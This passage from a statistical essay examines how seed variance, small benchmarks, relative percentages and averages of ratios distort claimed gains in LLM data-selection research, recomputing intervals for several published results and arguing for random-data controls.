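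Even variation this small can matter if the effect is small too. Zhang and colleagues' main results come from single runs. In one of them, their synthetic data beat ordinary text on the arithmetic test GSM8K by 94.16 to 93.93. Over three runs, the synthetic data averaged 93.78, so ordinary text came out ahead.

Results varied much more in other experiments. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. Standard DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and no variant was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. With that much noise and such a strict correction, a variant would typically have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance, so Li could have missed smaller real gains. In a separate experiment with three seeds at the same model size, the standard deviation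 for DPO was only 0.61, which suggests that a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of the variation itself.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one configuration of their 35-billion-parameter model with new seeds, after spending weeks interpreting differences between versions of a Greek reasoning dataset. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had attributed to data selection, a better corpus or a changed training schedule. They estimated that the variation from training was about twice the error from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

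Their scores look like those of two normal runs and one bad one, rather than evenly scattered variation. The bad run left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a more extreme example from training Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. Performance was unharmed with one seed and fell 11% with another, and with a third the model collapsed. If one run in five goes wrong like this, then about half the time none of three runs will be a bad one.

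Bad runs probably also explain the largest figures in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025), which fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on 13 tasks, nearly all classification, with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points on one task and 18.22 on another, RTE. (The paper labels these figures as variances, but its formula takes the square root.) RTE appears in two benchmark collections, and its average accuracy was 84.0% in one and 69.6% in the other, as one would expect if some runs in the second had hardly learned the task.

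| Study | Model and training | Runs | Test | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training* | LLaMA2-7B, full fine-tuning | 3 | Average of several benchmarks | 0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 14B, LoRA on ordinary text | 3 | Knowledge, arithmetic, programming | 0.1–0.6 |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Three models, 3B to 8B, standard fine-tuning | 5 | Tool use | 0.4–0.7 |
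| Li | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, DPO | 5 | GSM8K | 2.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6, 35B, LoRA | 3 | Greek reasoning | 4.4 |
| Zhou, Savova and Wang | RoBERTa-large | 5 | 13 tasks, one at a time | 0.1–18.2 |

The RoBERTa figures are the least relevant to chat models. A classifier usually gets a new output layer with random weights, which makes total failure more likely, whereas instruction tuning continues the task the model already learned in pre-training. The risk for judged benchmarks may also be smaller than the Greek result suggests. A program that looks for a final answer line can mark a good answer wrong when the line is missing, but an LLM judge would probably penalize the omission less.

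There is also reason to expect more variation on chat benchmarks. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two models with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Chat judges reward tone, length and level of detail, which are more like these biases than like factual knowledge.

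### Smaller training sets vary more

The selected-data model may vary more than the full-data model because it has less training data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences between seeds for BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, especially on small datasets. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 points for a classifier trained on 20% of the data and 0.73 for one trained on 50%. With all the data, four seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The two standard deviations come from only two seeds each, so their exact values are unreliable, but the direction agrees with the earlier work. Zhou, Savova and Wang found a weak tendency in the same direction across their tasks (a correlation of −0.25 between dataset size and variation).

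None of these studies fine-tuned a chat model on 1% of Alpaca. If the pattern holds there too, repeated runs matter most for the model trained on the subset, which takes the least compute to retrain. A team also couldn't measure how much the full-data model varies between runs and assume the same figure for the subset model.

### Measurements on judged benchmarks

Direct measurements of how much AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard scores vary between repeated training runs are scarce, partly because some teams repeat the runs but publish only the average. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, fine-tuned models with five seeds for each dataset and tested them on all three benchmarks, but their results tables give the means without the spread.

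The spread reported beside a score can also be mistaken for variation between training runs. *AlphaPO* (2025) lists an "STD" of 1.25 to 1.47 next to each AlpacaEval win rate, but this measures only variation across the benchmark's instructions. The scores come from the best run.

The closest test in data selection research is in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025). Its main experiments train and judge each model once. As a check, the team retrained two 8-billion-parameter models with three seeds on one question-and-answer dataset, and had GPT compare the selected-data model with each baseline. The average win rates were close to those from the single runs. This is reassuring for that method on that dataset, but the check covers only three seeds and one dataset, whose questions are narrower than those in a general chat benchmark.

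*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open chat models, includes AlpacaEval in an average over about a dozen benchmarks. Five training runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different seeds had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model had averages of 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Scores on individual benchmarks can vary more than the average, because gains on one cancel losses on another. If the seed affected a dozen benchmarks independently and equally, the standard deviation on each would be about 3.5 times as large, or 0.5 points for the small model and 4.6 for the large one. If the benchmarks moved together, these per-benchmark figures would be lower.

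*CaveBench* (2026) shows differences between runs cancelling out in the overall score on a physical-reasoning test. Two runs of the preference-tuning method SimPO both scored 57.2% overall, but on one group of 200 questions they scored 57% and 55%. Two runs of another method, KTO, scored 35.0% and 41.5% on that group.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a safety study, comes closest to reporting how much scores on an LLM-judged benchmark vary between repeated training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds for each combination. Another language model then judged whether the fine-tuned models complied with 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-1B trained on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

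These answers seem to have been generated with random sampling, but that can't easily explain a 9-point gap. With 440 requests, sampling has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the scores of five identical models would typically span less than 5 points. Fraser and colleagues also tested the models with sampling turned off and still found differences between seeds. But harmfulness probably varies more than chat quality does, because a slight change in how readily a model refuses can flip many verdicts, whereas a slight change in writing quality flips only the close ones. Fine-tuning also made the models clearly more harmful with every seed, so the study's main conclusion held.

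Research on mathematical reasoning had a similar problem with small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each, without retraining them, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The largest were on two competitions with 30 and 40 questions. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the highest figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations. Chat benchmarks have more questions, so this kind of noise is smaller.

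Together, these results make the assumed 1 point a reasonable guess for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval, though half a point or 2 points would not be surprising.

### A worked example with three runs

Suppose a team trains the selected-data and full-data models three times each. The selected-data model scores 2 points higher on average, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference is

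$$SE = 1 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.82$$

With so few runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution allows for this. Its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here six runs minus the two averages, or four, which gives 2.78. The 95% interval is therefore

$$2 \pm 2.78 \times 0.82 = 2 \pm 2.27$$

or −0.3 to 4.3 points. The difference is not quite significant (p = 0.07). With the multiplier of 1.96, the interval would have been 0.4 to 3.6, and the team would have wrongly announced a significant gain.

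With one run per model, the team cannot estimate the variation between runs from its results and would have to take a standard deviation from elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates that if the standard deviation comes from five runs of a single model, two single-run scores must differ by 3.93 standard deviations to be significantly different. The table applies the same approach to a 2-point gap and a standard deviation of 1 point.

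| Runs per model | Source of the standard deviation | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cannot be calculated |
| 1 | Three earlier runs of one model | −4.1 to 8.1 |
| 1 | Five earlier runs of one model | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| 1 | Known exactly | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 3 | These six runs | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| 4 | These eight runs | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 5 | These ten runs | 0.5 to 3.5 |

Even if the standard deviation is known exactly, two equally good datasets would produce a gap of at least 2 points about one time in six. If the selected data really is 2 points better, a single run of each model would rank the datasets in the wrong order about 8% of the time.

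These intervals treat the benchmark's questions as fixed. If the choice of questions adds a standard error of 1 point, the total standard error for three runs each rises from 0.82 to 1.29 points, and a 2-point gap is well short of significance.

Giving both models the same seed number does not help much. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared a model before and after DPO within each of five seeds, and found a gain of 0.089 on its main score, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. A selected-data model and a full-data model don't share earlier training in this way. They see different examples in different orders, so the luck of one run is a poor guide to the luck of the other.

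### The case against repeating runs

Many papers train each model only once. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called BeeS to select 10% of a preference dataset. In the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires, it explains the lack of repeated runs by saying that LLM experiments are "typically costly and relatively robust".

The claim about robustness is partly right. Changing the seed made little difference for the smaller Tulu 3 model or on the tool-use task, where the new method led standard fine-tuning by about 6 points on two of the three models. But how much a gain shows depends on its size relative to the variation between runs. Deng and colleagues report gains of 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval. If retraining has a standard deviation of 1 point, a useless selection method would lead by at least 3 points by chance only about 2% of the time. With the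 standard deviation of 2.27 points that Li measured for DPO, this would happen about one time in six. An 8-point lead would be unlikely in either case.

Deng and colleagues also found gains with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which is a better defence than the one in the checklist. If each comparison uses its own full-data model, luck affects the four base models separately, and a useless method would win all four comparisons only one time in 16. Winning all four doesn't show how large the gain is for any one model, and it doesn't help if the team tried several methods and reported the one that won every comparison.

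A statistically significant difference on the test questions can disappear when the model is retrained. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a contest entry whose error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, all with seed 42. The 95% interval for the change from 2,000 to 2,348 examples excluded zero. The team then retrained at each size with three new seeds. The average error rates were between 3.97% and 4.07%, and the best size differed from seed to seed. The apparent effect of dataset size, which is the kind of effect data-efficiency claims are about, had come from a single seed.

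The argument about cost is stronger for large models. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model took 32 GPUs for 6 hours, or 192 GPU-hours, and the 70-billion-parameter one took 3,200. Even so, the Tulu 3 team trained the large model with three seeds. (It then kept the best run as the final model, which is sensible for a product but would bias a comparison of datasets.)

Most data-selection experiments take far less compute. Li's study needed about 235 GPU-hours for some 240 runs, mostly on small models. At AlpaGasus's training times (14 minutes for the subset and 80 for all of Alpaca), training each model three times would have taken 4.7 hours instead of 1.6. Generating and judging the new models' answers would add to the time and cost, but only modestly for a few hundred questions.

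Training on a subset takes less time, so the best plan is to repeat the subset runs more often than the full-data runs. If both models' scores vary equally between runs, the most precise comparison for a given amount of computing divides the runs according to the square root of how many times longer a full-data run takes. For AlpaGasus, that means about 2.4 subset runs for each full-data run. Seven subset runs and three full-data runs would take 5.6 hours and give a slightly smaller standard error than four of each, which would take 6.3 hours. The full-data runs don't need repeating for each new subset size or selection method, so a paper that tests six subsets can compare them all with the same three full-data models.

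## Published claims recomputed, in points and in percent

Data-selection papers rarely report confidence intervals, but readers can often calculate them from the reported scores. The intervals below, for three papers from 2025 and one from 2026, cover only the error from the choice of questions. They are too narrow because they leave out variation between training runs. The AlpacaEval intervals also count every item as won or not won, and they use the unpaired formula because the papers report averages instead of item-level scores. These two simplifications usually make the intervals too wide, which partly offsets the error from leaving out training variation.

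### MIG: 5% of Tulu 3

In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the AlpaGasus team) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, or about 5%. Their method tags each example with topics, links related topics in a graph, and repeatedly adds the example that contributes the most high-quality material on topics the subset doesn't yet cover well. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 8.94% after training on the full dataset and 14.66% after training on the subset.

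These percentages match 72 and 118 wins out of 805, so the judge, an open-weight model called CompassJudger, seems to have given plain verdicts instead of probabilities. The standard errors are 1.0 and 1.2 points for the two win rates and 1.6 points for their difference. The gain is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 8.9, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. Adding run-to-run noise of 1 point per model widens the interval to between 1.5 and 9.9 points. With noise of 2 points per model, the interval would include zero.

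The size of the gain is less certain. Chen and colleagues report 16 versions of the selected-data model with different settings for the topic graph, and the headline result comes from the version with the best overall average. The 16 AlpacaEval win rates range from 10.7% to 16.0%, with a mean of 13.1%. All of them beat the full-data model, but the average gain is 4.2 points, which is a better guess for someone who uses the method without tuning it on the benchmarks. (As in Jiang and colleagues' tests, all 16 share a single full-data model.)

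The gains with another base model and other datasets are smaller. The table shows them in points and as a percentage of the full-data model's win rate, with 95% intervals in brackets. A later part of this section explains how to calculate the intervals for the percentages.

| Dataset and base model | Wins of 805, full → selected | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 118 | 5.7 (2.6 to 8.9) | 64% (24 to 116) |
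| Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B | 73 → 95 | 2.7 (−0.3 to 5.7) | 30% (−3 to 74) |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 → 63 | 2.4 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 43% (−1 to 108) |
| X_sota (a pool of chat data), Llama-3.1-8B | 31 → 43 | 1.5 (−0.6 to 3.5) | 39% (−12 to 118) |

In the last row, 12 extra wins out of 805 become a relative gain of 39%.

Some of the gain on Tulu 3 may come from training on less data. Chen and colleagues rescale three judged benchmarks (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench) to 0–100 and average them. With Llama, the full-data model scored 38.40, a model trained on 50,000 random examples scored 39.36, and the MIG model scored 42.99. Random data therefore accounts for about a fifth of the 4.59-point gain with Llama, and for nearly half of the gain with Qwen. Both fractions are rough, since the random Llama model won three fewer AlpacaEval items than the full-data model.

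On six benchmarks with exact scoring, the full-data Llama model scored 68.79 and the selected-data model 67.64. The selected-data model's losses were mostly in arithmetic and programming. On GSM8K it solved 950 of 1,319 problems, while the full-data model solved 1,100. This loss of 11.4 ± 3.1 points is far better established than the gain on AlpacaEval.

The paper's introduction also reports an average gain of 1.73 over nine benchmarks. That average gives the three judged benchmarks together as much weight as the six exactly scored ones. If all nine are weighted equally, the gain falls to 0.76 points.

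### BeeS: seven gains in the same direction

The BeeS method of Deng and colleagues estimates how much better the preferred response in each pair is, using a separate reward model and a small preference-tuned model. A low estimate from either model lowers a pair's combined score, and the method keeps the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest scores. The abstract reports improvements of 3% to 8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 over training on the full dataset.

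The table recalculates all seven comparisons. Llama-UltraFeedback is a version of the dataset with responses written by a Llama model.

| Model and dataset | Plain win rate, full → selected | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors | Relative gain | Length-controlled gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base, UltraFeedback | 15.30 → 19.09 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 25% | 2.21 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 26.54 → 30.46 | 3.92 | 1.7 | 15% | 1.39 |
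| Llama-3 base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 16.45 → 20.01 | 3.56 | 1.9 | 22% | 1.75 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 32.44 → 36.47 | 4.03 | 1.7 | 12% | 4.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.77 → 20.53 | 1.76 | 0.9 | 9% | 8.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.24 → 43.78 | 5.54 | 2.3 | 14% | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.81 → 49.74 | 2.93 | 1.2 | 6% | 0.21 |

The abstract's range of 3 to 8 can be reproduced only by taking the larger of each model's two gains. The 8 is Mistral's length-controlled gain, and the 3 is Qwen2.5-14B's plain gain. Taking the smaller gains would give a range of 0.2 to 5.5 points.

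Only two of the seven plain gains exceed 1.96 standard errors. The use of the unpaired formula probably matters most here, because five of the seven would be significant if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions. The item-level scores would be enough to determine how many are significant.

All seven gains are positive on both measures. If the comparisons were independent, a method with no effect would win all seven one time in 128, but the comparisons share the same 805 questions and judge. For each dataset, the two Llama models were probably also trained on the same subset, because the scores used to select it come from other models.

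This sharing can have a large effect. If the errors in the gains have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance that a useless method wins all $n$ comparisons is $1/(n+1)$, or one in eight for seven comparisons.

The same problem affects the average gain. The gain averages 3.8 points across the four Llama comparisons, which is 3.6 standard errors if the errors are independent, 2.3 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.8 if they are identical. Repeating the experiment on other base models guards against a lucky training run, but testing whether the gain depends on these particular questions requires new ones.

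Qi and colleagues also report beating the full dataset with nearly the opposite rule, which puts pairs with negative implicit reward gaps first. When Deng and colleagues tried something similar on a 3-billion-parameter model, training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with very negative gaps gave a win rate of 37% on the original AlpacaEval, against 81% for the full dataset. At least one of these findings probably depends on details of the set-up, which is another reason for caution.

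### ProDS: what a score of 1.03 compares

In *ProDS*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose training examples that push a model's weights towards the responses GPT-4 prefers on a sample of prompts like those in the test. One result is a winning score of 1.03 on the 218 WizardLM questions, from 73 wins, 79 ties and 66 losses. The standard error is 0.054, so the 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 1.14.

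This score compares a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a selected 10% of Alpaca with the same model trained on all of it. The row's labels, "Rand. (10%)" and "Full (100%)", name the two models that wrote the sample responses GPT-4 compared during selection, so the score is not a comparison of random data with the full dataset. The row is a variant from an ablation (a test of how much each part of a method matters), and the default version scored 1.06.

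| 10% of Alpaca against all of it | Wins / ties / losses | Winning score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ablation variant | 73 / 79 / 66 | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, default | 74 / 84 / 60 | 1.06 | 0.96 to 1.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89 / 70 / 59 | 1.14 | 1.03 to 1.25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 89 / 67 / 62 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 78 / 68 / 72 | 1.03 | 0.92 to 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 78 / 67 / 73 | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.13 |
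| Llama-3.2-1B, random 10% | 52 / 61 / 105 | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.86 |

The intervals for two of the six selected-data scores exclude 1.00, both narrowly. The evidence that selection matters at all is much stronger, because a random 10% did clearly worse than the full dataset. It is therefore safer to conclude that a well-chosen tenth of Alpaca can roughly match the full dataset than that it beats it.

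Guo and colleagues guided their selection of training data with 36 prompts that they apparently drew from the WizardLM test set. The reported counts still add up to all 218 test questions, so about one in six of those questions may have influenced the selection.

Small differences in the ablations are also easy to over-interpret. The paper treats the difference between 1.03 and 1.06 as minimal and as evidence that the method is robust, but it treats drops from 1.06 to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.94 as evidence that each part of the method helps. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 0.15 either way, which is larger than any of these differences. Only one variant, at 0.83, is clearly worse than the default.

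### A claim from 2026

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports advantages of 21.5% and 26.1% for training on 10% of a dataset, which are winning scores of 1.215 and 1.261. On a second dataset, the scores were 1.169 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.308 for Mistral-7B. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the five test sets, which Jiang and colleagues also used, have 1,030 questions in total.

The paper does not report the number of ties, but fewer ties mean more noise, so assuming there were none gives the worst case. Under that assumption, the interval for 1.215 is 1.16 to 1.27, and even the lowest of the four scores stays well above 1.00. This is much stronger evidence than the ProDS results, mostly because the test is nearly five times as large.

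The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are less favourable. Selected data raised the plain win rate in all four settings, but by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. The largest rise, from 5.65% to 7.50%, is 1.5 standard errors. With length control, the win rate rose in two settings and fell by 1.6 and 1.8 points in the other two, so longer answers may explain some of the plain gains. One of these two falls is doubtful because the paper reports identical full-data AlpacaEval scores for Llama and Mistral on one dataset, probably through a copying error.

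### One sign, several meanings

All four papers use numbers that look like percentages but measure different things. The "+5.73%" in the MIG abstract is a difference of 5.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 64%. The "3% to 8%" for BeeS is also in points. The "+21.5%" in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* corresponds to a win rate of 60.75%, which is 10.75 points above an even split. A reader who treats all three as the same measure would conclude that the last gain is about four times the first.

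The MIG abstract also reports "+6.89% on Wildbench", which is a gain in points, from −24.66 to −17.77. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, so the gain equals 3.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale like AlpacaEval's. A relative percentage would make no sense here because the starting score is negative.

### Why low baselines inflate relative gains

A relative gain is the gain in points divided by the baseline, which here is the full-data model's score. In the four Llama comparisons for BeeS, the gains are almost identical, at 3.6 to 4.0 points, but the relative gains range from 12% to 25% because the baselines range from 32% down to 15%.

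A low baseline on AlpacaEval mostly means that the comparison answers come from a much stronger model. Suppose the selected-data model beats the full-data model 60.75% of the time, as in the 2026 example, which gives it odds of about 1.55 to 1. If the same advantage multiplied the odds of beating GPT-4 Turbo by 1.55, an AlpacaEval win rate of 5.65% would become 8.5%. The same advantage could therefore be reported as a gain of 10.75 points (21.5%) over an even 50% in the head-to-head comparison, or as a gain of 2.8 points (50%) on AlpacaEval.

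Relative gains also depend on whether you count wins or losses. On the original AlpacaEval, with its weaker comparison answers, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 pairs from BeeS won 91.68% of the time, and the model trained on the full dataset won 80.99%. That is 13% more wins or 56% fewer losses. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it is 2.6 for wins and the reciprocal, 1/2.6, for losses.

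A low baseline may also be low partly by chance. Such an error inflates the relative gain in two ways, by increasing the gain in points and by reducing the baseline it is divided by. If the true win rate of the full-data Llama model in the MIG study were one standard error higher, at 9.9%, the gain would fall from 5.7 to 4.7 points and the relative gain from 64% to 47%.

### An interval for a ratio

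The baseline for MIG, 8.94, comes from only 72 wins, so it is uncertain too. Dividing the interval for the gain, 2.6 to 8.9 points, by this baseline gives a relative gain of about 29% to 99%, but that range treats the baseline as exact.

The usual solution is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. If the selected-data model wins $S$ of $N$ items and the full-data model wins $F$, the standard error is

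$$SE\left(\ln\frac{S}{F}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{F} - \frac{2}{N}}$$

With 118 and 72 wins out of 805, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.494, with a standard error of 0.141. The 95% interval for the logarithm is 0.218 to 0.770, which corresponds to ratios of 1.24 to 2.16. The relative gain is therefore 64%, with an interval from 24% to 116%. The interval extends further above 64% than below it because lowering the baseline by a given amount raises the ratio more than raising the baseline by the same amount lowers it.

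Fieller's method avoids logarithms. It tries every possible ratio $R$ and keeps those for which the data are consistent with the selected-data model's true win rate being exactly $R$ times the full-data model's:

$$(p_S - R\,p_F)^2 \le 1.96^2\left(SE_S^2 + R^2\,SE_F^2\right)$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_F$ are the two observed win rates. For MIG, this gives an interval of 25% to 119%, nearly the same answer. With item-level scores, one would subtract $2\,R\,r\,SE_S\,SE_F$ inside the last brackets, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results. This would usually narrow the interval.

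The log-ratio and Fieller methods disagree when the baseline is very poorly measured. Suppose the full-data model wins 3 of 80 items and the selected-data model wins 6. A paper could report that the win rate doubled. The log-ratio interval runs from about half to nearly eight times the baseline. Fieller's interval starts at 0.4 times the baseline and has no upper limit, because 3 wins out of 80 are too few to rule out a true baseline close to zero. An interval with no upper limit is awkward to report, but it correctly shows that such a test gives almost no information about the ratio.

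### Averages of ratios

Some papers divide the selected-data model's score by the full-data model's on each benchmark and average the results:

$$ARP = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{selected}_k}{\text{full}_k}$$

ARP is average relative performance, and $K$ is the number of benchmarks. A value above 100 supposedly means that the subset beat the full dataset.

In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this measure for models that answer questions about images. The arithmetic is the same, although the scores don't come from win rates. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5% of a dataset and reported an ARP of 100.13.

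| Benchmark | Full data | Selected 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 9.05 | 15.10 | 167% |
| MME | 1350.72 | 955.55 | 71% |
| MMBench | 64.86 | 60.48 | 93% |
| ScienceQA | 77.89 | 72.88 | 94% |
| AI2D | 63.18 | 60.23 | 95% |
| ChartQA | 73.44 | 68.84 | 94% |
| InfoVQA | 49.67 | 46.09 | 93% |
| OCRBench | 71.00 | 67.30 | 95% |

The selected-data model was worse on seven of the eight benchmarks, with an average ratio of 90.6% on those seven. Its ratio on the eighth is high enough to offset the others because the full-data model scored only 9.05 there. Sun and colleagues had already dropped four other benchmarks for this model because its full-data scores were extremely poor, so they saw part of the problem.

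An average of ratios also depends on which model is the denominator. Inverting every ratio before averaging puts the full-data model at 105.0% of the selected-data model's performance, so each model is better than the other by the same measure. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, gives consistent answers in both directions and puts the selected-data model at 97.4% of the full-data model's performance.

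The effect also appears in one of the paper's main results, an ARP of 100.76 for 5% of the Vision-Flan dataset. Five scores rose and eight fell. A gain of 5.7 points on InfoVQA, from a baseline of 15.5, added 2.8 to the ARP, while a loss of 10.7 points on AI2D, from a baseline of 52.1, subtracted only 1.6. The plain average, excluding MME because it uses a different scale, fell from 38.9 to 37.6.

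The same problem occurs with text models. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports an ARP of 105.58 for a model trained on 10% of a text dataset. The ARP is above 100 only because of one question-answering test, HotpotQA, where the score rose from 8.79 to 19.77. The average ratio on the other 12 measures was about 95.6%.

"95% of full-data performance" can also sound more impressive than it is, because a model scores above zero before preference tuning. In the BeeS experiments, Llama-3 Instruct had a win rate of 22.57% before any preference tuning and 26.54% after tuning on all of UltraFeedback, so using no preference data gives 85% of full-data performance. The share of the full-data improvement that the subset achieves would be more informative, but that ratio is also very noisy when the full dataset improves the model by only 4 points.

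### When a relative figure is useful

Relative figures work well for quantities that have a natural zero and where people care about proportions, such as training time in data selection or rates of rare failures. The AlpaGasus study cut training time from 80 minutes to 14, a saving of 82%. A team with a bigger model can expect to save a similar proportion, but not a similar number of minutes. If a model's rate of harmful answers falls from 2% to 1%, users see half as many of them, which "1 point" would understate.

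Improvements in win rate against GPT-4 Turbo should not usually be expressed as relative gains, since a model that goes from 4% to 8% is not twice as good in any sense a user would notice. If a paper does give a relative gain, readers need both original scores and an interval for the ratio. Points are usually clearer, particularly when the noise is also reported. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos report the gap between two of their Greek models as 0.5 points and 0.31 standard deviations of the noise, which shows that it is small and well within chance.

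## Replications that compare selected data with random data

The experiments so far mostly compare a model trained on selected data with one trained on the full dataset. Several teams have tested popular selection methods against random subsets of the same size, and most of the methods look much weaker in that comparison. The main exceptions are methods that use examples of the target task to select the data.

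### Why random data is the right control

A selected-data model differs from a full-data model in two ways: it trained on different examples, and on fewer of them, which usually also means fewer updates to the weights. If light training happens to suit the benchmark, or if the training settings suit small datasets, almost any small subset will beat the full dataset. A random-data model separates the two explanations:

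$$\text{selected} - \text{full} = (\text{selected} - \text{random}) + (\text{random} - \text{full})$$

The first bracket is the effect of selecting data well, and the second is the effect of training on less data. The second can be large. Random data accounts for 1.47 of the 2.43 points in Qi and colleagues' best result, and for about a fifth of MIG's gain with Llama.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) saw the same thing on a larger scale in *Chasing Random*. Their random-data and selected-data models both often beat the full-data model. They had not tuned the full-data model's training settings for each dataset, and they suggest this as one possible reason.

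Subsets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text, because random examples are usually shorter than those picked by a method like "take the longest responses". *TRIM* avoids this by giving every method 800,000 tokens from a mixture of Alpaca and Dolly. It compares random selection with removing near-duplicates, and with removing near-duplicates and then selecting for variety. The 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on the three subsets differed by less than 0.2% in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on held-out text, with random selection slightly ahead. This is a small test, and random data probably has an advantage on perplexity if the held-out text comes from the same mixture.

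The comparison also depends on how the random data is sampled. Ivison and colleagues drew from a pool of 5.8 million examples, of which 4.1 million came from a single source, Open Orca. Training on 10,000 purely random examples gave an AlpacaEval score of 15.1, while drawing equally from every source gave 29.0. Balanced sampling is a mild form of curation, so a method that beats only the unbalanced version may do little more than avoid the largest source.

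Finally, one random subset is not enough. Suppose a team trains one selected-data model and $R$ random-data models, each on a new random subset, and the scores of the random-data models have a standard deviation of $s$. If the selected-data model's score is equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}$$

Because $s$ is itself an estimate, the selected-data model must lead by about 3.0 standard deviations to be significantly better when there are five random subsets, and by about 5.0 when there are three.

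### Methods that look for generally good data

Diddee and Ippolito tested four selection methods: AlpaGasus's ChatGPT grades, the longest responses, IFD and DEITA. They used each method to select 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and Evol-Instruct, which range from 15,000 to 196,000 examples. Including the random controls, they tested more than 60 configurations, all with the original LLaMA-7B. They used three seeds for the random subsets.

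For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each selected-data model directly with random-data models, and the results were corrected for length. Only DEITA beat random data in every configuration, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The other methods beat random data in some settings and lost to it in others. On Dolly, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a team that chose its method from a trial at the smaller size would have picked the worst one for the larger size.

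Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. To save money, the evaluation used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 2.9 points for a head-to-head win rate. Beating random selection in all 12 combinations of dataset and size is also a demanding standard. If the errors were independent, a method with a true win rate of 54% in every combination would do so only about one time in three. And Dolly has just 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 must share at least half their contents. The ranking of methods at that size may therefore mean very little.

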